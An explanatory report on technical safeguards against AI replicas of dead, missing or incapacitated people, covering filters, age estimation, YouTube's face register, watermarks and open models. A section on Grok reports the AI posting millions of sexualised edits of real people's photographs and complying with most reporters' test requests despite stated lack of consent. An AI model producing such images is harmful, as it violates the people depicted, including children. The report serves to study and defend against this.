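Technical safeguards can act when a user types a request or uploads a video, before anybody has to ask for removal. Some work only if the software can identify the person in the picture, which usually means that person has registered their face. Others depend only on the kind of picture, so they can also protect people who never registered, including those who have died.

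### Filters on words and photographs

The simplest safeguard refuses any request that contains a name on a blocklist. Somebody has to add each name, so these lists tend to cover famous people. Character.AI's blocklists missed Jennifer Crecente. Listing everyone who has died would not work either, because it would also block requests about the many living people who share their names. A name filter also can't catch a request that supplies a photograph instead of a name.

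Content filters do not depend on names, so a woman in a care home gets the same protection from them as a senator. One program checks the request before the generator runs, and another may check the finished picture, for example for nudity. But filters can only enforce rules about what is visible in the request or the picture. The schoolteacher's sleeping-pill advertisement looks like any other advertisement, so no program could tell from it that she had never agreed.

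A provider can also limit what users may do with uploaded photographs. This requires only face detection (whether a picture contains a face), not face recognition (whose face it is). A rule against editing any real person's face therefore covers the dead and the missing without a register of them, but it would also stop a widower from repairing a torn wedding photograph. Face detection also makes mistakes, as it did with many faces in the CommonPool dataset.

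Software can also check a face by estimating the person's age from a photograph. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that runs the main public tests of face software, evaluates programs that do this. In its 2024 results, the best program was off by an average of 3.1 years on visa photographs, down from 4.3 years in its 2014 tests.

An average error of three years in estimating age matters a great deal near 18. If the errors followed a bell curve, the software would mistake about 30% of 16-year-olds for adults. If a provider treated everyone who looks under 25 as a child, it would wrongly pass only about 1% of 16-year-olds, but it would refuse about 10% of 30-year-olds. These figures are rough. The average covers all ages, and errors for teenagers tend to be smaller, but snapshots and generated pictures are harder to judge than visa photographs. A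 provider that refuses sexual pictures of every real person does not need to know anyone's age to enforce that rule.

### Checks that need a live person

In a live-face check, a user looks into the camera and perhaps turns her head or reads out some numbers, and the software checks that a live person is present. OpenAI used such a recording for consenting Sora users. A provider that refuses every face that has not passed the check protects dead and missing people, because nobody can enrol them.

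The check works less well for young children and for adults who lack capacity, because someone else can put them in front of the camera. A son can hold a phone up to his mother, who has advanced dementia, and ask her to smile. The software can confirm that she is there, but not that she understands what she is agreeing to. A provider could also require confirmation from someone independent, such as a doctor or a social worker, though few people would arrange that for a birthday video.

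With a live check, a provider can compare an uploaded photograph with the uploader's face and refuse the request if they differ. This takes one comparison and needs no register of the people depicted, but all users must submit their own faces before they can edit a portrait.

### YouTube's register of faces

Platforms can also search uploaded videos for replicas. *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) describes how YouTube does this. An adult who owns or manages a channel submits a government identity document and a short video of her face. Software turns the video into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face. YouTube then scans each new upload once and shows her any video in which her face seems to be altered or generated. It does not scan older videos.

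A person whose face appears in an AI-generated video can ask YouTube to remove it, and YouTube considers, among other things, whether the video is parody or satire. Since August 2026, the person has also been able to make a claim that can block the video completely. The uploader can dispute the claim on one of four grounds, including the person's explicit consent and the public interest. Labelling the video as AI-generated does not give the uploader permission to use the person's face.

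YouTube first offered its likeness detection tool to a small group of well-known creators in 2025 and opened it to members of its partner programme that October. It added some politicians and journalists in March 2026, entertainers with agents in April, and every creator aged 18 or over in May, though not in every country. In September it added voice matching (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*). TikTok has been testing a similar tool, according to *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool* (Priyadarshini, 2026).

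These expansions all covered adults who could show an identity document and film themselves. Missing and dead people can do neither, and children are too young to enrol. Someone with dementia might get through the steps with help, but YouTube relies on enrolled people's consent to process their data, and that consent would be invalid if the person did not understand what they were agreeing to.

Registering before death helps only for a while, because YouTube keeps the template for at most three years after the person last signed in. If the film actor last signed in on the day he died, 1 June 2026, his template would be gone by June 2029, while California's right over his likeness would last until 2096. Until the template is deleted, a manager or editor of his channel could probably keep reviewing and reporting matches, because YouTube asks them for no further proof of authority. His daughter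 could do this only if he had given her access to the channel.

### How often a register would match the wrong person

A register could in principle accept old photographs and a death certificate in place of a live video. Suppose it held one million faces, and the software wrongly matched two strangers once in every million comparisons. The platform would compare each new face it scanned with all one million registered faces. The probability of no false match would be 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 37%, so an unrelated person would have about a 63% chance of matching at least one registered face.

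Better software makes false matches much less likely. *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (ID Tech Wire, 2024) reports that in NIST's tests, NEC's software missed the right person in 0.15% of searches when its threshold allowed a false match in one search in 1,000. The false-match rate applies to a search of the whole register, so it directly replaces the 63%. For a register of one million faces, it corresponds to about one false match in a billion comparisons.

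Children are harder to tell apart than adults. In one large test, at a threshold where a commercial program wrongly matched 0.1% of adult pairs, it wrongly matched 1.3% of pairs of four-year-olds. The last row of the table assumes the same thirteenfold increase for the better software.

| Assumption | Unrelated faces, out of 10,000, that match somebody in the register |
|---|---|
| One false match in a million comparisons | about 6,320 |
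| NIST's 2024 result for NEC | 10 |
| The same software with young children's faces | about 130 |

In 2025 YouTube said that people uploaded more than 20 million videos a day. If each contained one unregistered face, the first assumption would produce about 20 million false matches a day, or 20 for every registered person, which is more than any family would keep checking. With NIST's figure there would be about 20,000, so the schoolteacher's daughter would see a stranger's video about once every 50 days and could quickly dismiss it. Because relatives look alike, the system might also flag her own videos as replicas of her mother.

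The figures for NEC come from reasonably good photographs. NIST (2019) attributed most of the remaining errors to long-term ageing, facial injury and poor pictures. In at least 5% of images, the scores for right and wrong matches were so close that a person had to decide. Software has improved since then, but the schoolteacher's family might have only a staff photograph taken twenty years before the replica was supposedly filmed.

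Age also affects accuracy. In its 2019 study of demographic effects, NIST found that false matches were more common among children and elderly people than among middle-aged adults. Care home residents are therefore among those for whom a register would work worst. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now gives indicators of how both kinds of error vary with age, sex and race for each program NIST tests, so whoever ran a register could at least choose a program that did well on elderly people's faces.

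Children's faces also change quickly. An older face recognition program built for research, tested on 919 children aged 2 to 18, recognised about 84% of them in photographs taken a year apart, but only 60% after three years. A mother who registered her missing son when he was four would have to replace his picture often, but she has no new ones.

None of these tests used replicas. A generated face only approximates the real one, so software may miss replicas more often than it misses photographs. YouTube's help page describes the tool as experimental and doesn't give its miss rate.

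### The privacy cost of a register

YouTube scans everyone's face, including children's, to find people who have enrolled. It says that it discards the scans of everyone else immediately and that the tool cannot identify anybody who has not enrolled. Its legal basis for scanning them is legitimate interests, not consent.

That may be a weak basis in Europe, because legitimate interests are not among the exceptions that allow a company to use biometric data to identify people. The EU's data-protection authorities have considered a hotel that scans every guest's face to recognise a few important guests who agreed to it, and concluded that this would be illegal unless all the other guests had agreed too. YouTube could argue that it never tries to identify people who never registered, but the hotel could have made the same argument about its other guests.

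The security company Malwarebytes reports in *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* that privacy advocates worry about people getting used to giving biometric data to large platforms. People can't change their face after its template leaks as easily as they can change a stolen password. Such a leak would harm the dead less than the living, so a register of dead people's faces that the platforms don't run might be easier to justify than one of people in care.

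A register of missing adults would also be dangerous because it could reveal where they are. YouTube's tool sometimes shows genuine footage of the enrolled person along with the replicas. If a violent husband could register the wife who left him, each new video of her might reveal where she lives. The police could hold the register and tell relatives only about replicas, but then an officer would have to watch each match to decide whether it was real.

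### Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark is a pattern that a generator adds to a picture, too faint for people to notice but detectable by software. A provenance record is signed information attached to a file that records which tool made it and who edited it. Neither depends on who the picture shows. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), rules requiring machine-readable marks on AI-generated content and labels on deepfakes began to apply on 2 August.

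Watermarks show that a picture is AI-made but do not prevent anyone from making it. They would help the family of a missing man who receive a picture of him with a ransom demand, although a picture without a watermark could still be AI-made. They do not help relatives who object to a replica that everyone knows to be fake.

Platforms have often failed to pass provenance information on to viewers. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded one Sora video with an intact provenance record to eight large social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, in the description under it. In a larger test the same month, the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated pictures and videos on several platforms, which correctly labelled about 30% of them. Watermarks can also fail when someone deliberately attacks them. In a 2025 University of Waterloo study, the best scheme tested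 recognised only 43% of its watermarked images after the researchers' attack.

| Safeguard | What it depends on | Somebody dead or missing | An adult without capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name filter | a name on a list | protected only if listed | protected only if listed |
| Content filter | the type of picture | protected from the banned types | protected from the banned types |
| Refusal to edit real faces | detecting a face | protected | protected |
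| Age estimation | apparent age | protected if she looks like a child | no protection |
| Live-face check | a person at the camera | protected if the provider refuses everybody else | a helper could get her through it |
| Register of faces | identity document, live video and consent | protected for a few years if she enrolled herself | the same |
| Watermark or provenance record | a generator that adds it | shows that the picture is artificial | shows that the picture is artificial |

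### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

The safeguards in the table that need no register work only if a provider uses them. After X let Grok edit other people's photographs, users could reply to a photograph and ask Grok to show the person in it without clothes, in a bikini or in a sexual pose, and Grok posted the result publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest surged on 31 December, when X's owner, Elon Musk, shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about fourteen times as many as in the nine days before.

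Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 of the images with two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, judged 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images to be sexualised. Its estimate of three million is higher partly because it also counted men and children.

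The nonprofit found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the estimate is based on only 101 cases, sampling error alone means the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. The nonprofit's definition included underwear and swimwear, and it did not examine users' requests, so the count includes some pictures of fictional people and some that users made of themselves. On 15 January, 29% of the children's images from the sample were still on X, according to SW Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. Nobody has estimated how many of the people shown were dead, missing or unable to consent.

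On 8 January X limited image generation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week it said that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. The rule did not cover Grok's separate app and website.

To test the changes, nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked Grok for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented or was vulnerable. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused similar requests. The test was small and the reporters chose the wording, but the comparison suggests that refusing was technically feasible. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) still cited the finding in October. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised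 Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that a separate investigation in June found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok's platform.

Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that the company behind Grok removed safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The Digital Services Act requires X to assess its service's risks every year, but none of its three reports mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. The European Commission's investigation was still undecided in early December.

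The British regulator, Ofcom, has not decided either. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, it is now focusing on X's duties over illegal content, including intimate images and child abuse material, and aims to publish an update this year. In February, Ofcom (2026) also explained that the Online Safety Act covers AI chatbots only to a limited extent. It could not investigate images that people create in the separate Grok service. The investigation would therefore not cover a man who used that service to undress his dead neighbour in a photograph and kept the result to himself.

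On 23 November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued X and related companies under their states' consumer-protection laws. Virginia argues that most major developers had built their products to refuse sexualised images, while Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. Grok's developer, SpaceX Super Intelligence (formerly xAI), replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool.

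The states claim that the companies misled consumers, so they do not need any of the people in the pictures to come forward, but private lawsuits need a plaintiff. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) describes a lawsuit by three Tennessee teenagers, which alleges that abusers turned one girl's yearbook and homecoming photographs into sexual material. xAI, which developed Grok, has tried to shift the blame to users. In July it sued a South Carolina man who had allegedly used Grok to make child abuse images, its first case of that kind (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*).

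### Real faces on invented people

A synthetic identity often has no real name for software to filter and causes no scandal that would attract a regulator. Measurements of synthetic identities are much poorer than those for Grok, and most count fake accounts or fraud attempts without recording whose face was used.

The best recent official finding on scams is the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December. It says that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram produced billions of impressions in the EU. Some showed AI-generated imitations of public figures who had supposedly made money from an investment. The Commission also criticised Meta for failing to detect fake accounts that scammers created to post such advertisements in bulk. Meta can still reply, and the finding does not separate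 AI-generated advertisements from the rest.

As one remedy, the Commission suggests that Meta verify who is behind each advertisement. That would help the schoolteacher's daughter more than face matching would, because the company selling sleeping pills would have to identify itself before showing her mother's face, and the daughter would know whom to sue.

Private faces on ordinary profiles are harder to count. Kai-Cheng Yang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that 0.021% to 0.044% of active Twitter accounts, around 10,000 a day, used a face from one well-known type of generator. This is a lower bound, since the method could not recognise pictures from newer generators. The estimate covers only faces that belong to no particular person, so it would miss a scammer who used a dead man's holiday photographs on a dating profile.

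Some AI influencers, which are invented personalities with social media accounts, use a real person's body. In 2024, 404 Media reported on more than 1,000 AI influencer accounts on Instagram, about 100 of which had taken real videos of women, often models and adult performers, and replaced their faces with generated ones. A register of faces cannot help these women, because their faces are no longer in the videos. To find the videos, they would have to recognise their own tattoos, rooms or movements, and nobody is likely to do that for a performer who has died.

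Banks and employers run their own checks, which usually compare an applicant's face with an identity document. Entrust, a company that sells such checks, reported one attempted deepfake every five minutes across its customers in 2024. This figure includes only the attempts Entrust noticed, and the company benefits when customers are worried. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 3,000 job applicants, 6% admitted to posing as somebody else in an interview or having somebody pose as them, with or without AI.

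In June 2025, American prosecutors announced that people working for North Korea had used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get remote jobs at more than 100 companies. A year earlier, the security firm KnowBe4 had hired such a worker after four video interviews. His application combined a real American's stolen identity with a stock photograph altered with AI.

Checking names and numbers protects the dead better than checking faces does. American banks can compare an applicant's Social Security number with government death records, and a match should stop the application regardless of the face submitted. No comparable list exists for adults who have lost mental capacity, and a public one would help fraudsters find targets. Police hold records of missing people, but banks do not routinely search them.

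### Openly released models

Filters, upload limits, age checks and live-face checks run on the provider's computers, outside the model, so they no longer apply when a developer publishes the model for anyone to run on their own computer. Watermarks have the same weakness. Most add-ons that copy a particular person's face are made for these published models.

Before release, a developer can still keep sexual images of real people out of the training data. It can also avoid training one model on both children's pictures and sexual material, so that the model is worse at combining them. Several large AI companies promised in 2024 to keep the two apart. These measures protect everyone, including people who will never be in any register. Users can partly undo these protections by training the model further, but that takes more effort than typing a request into Grok did.

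After a model is released, the remaining technical safeguards are on the sites where people publish its output. A site can filter nudity or match registered faces without knowing which model produced a picture. It can do nothing about a replica that someone keeps on their computer or sends to a few friends in an encrypted chat. If the person depicted is dead or has advanced dementia, probably nobody will look for it.

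Outsiders also struggle to check how well developers' precautions work, especially in protecting children. A charity that tested a model by prompting it for abuse images could commit a crime if the model produced them. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised developers and child-protection organisations run such tests legally before a model is released.
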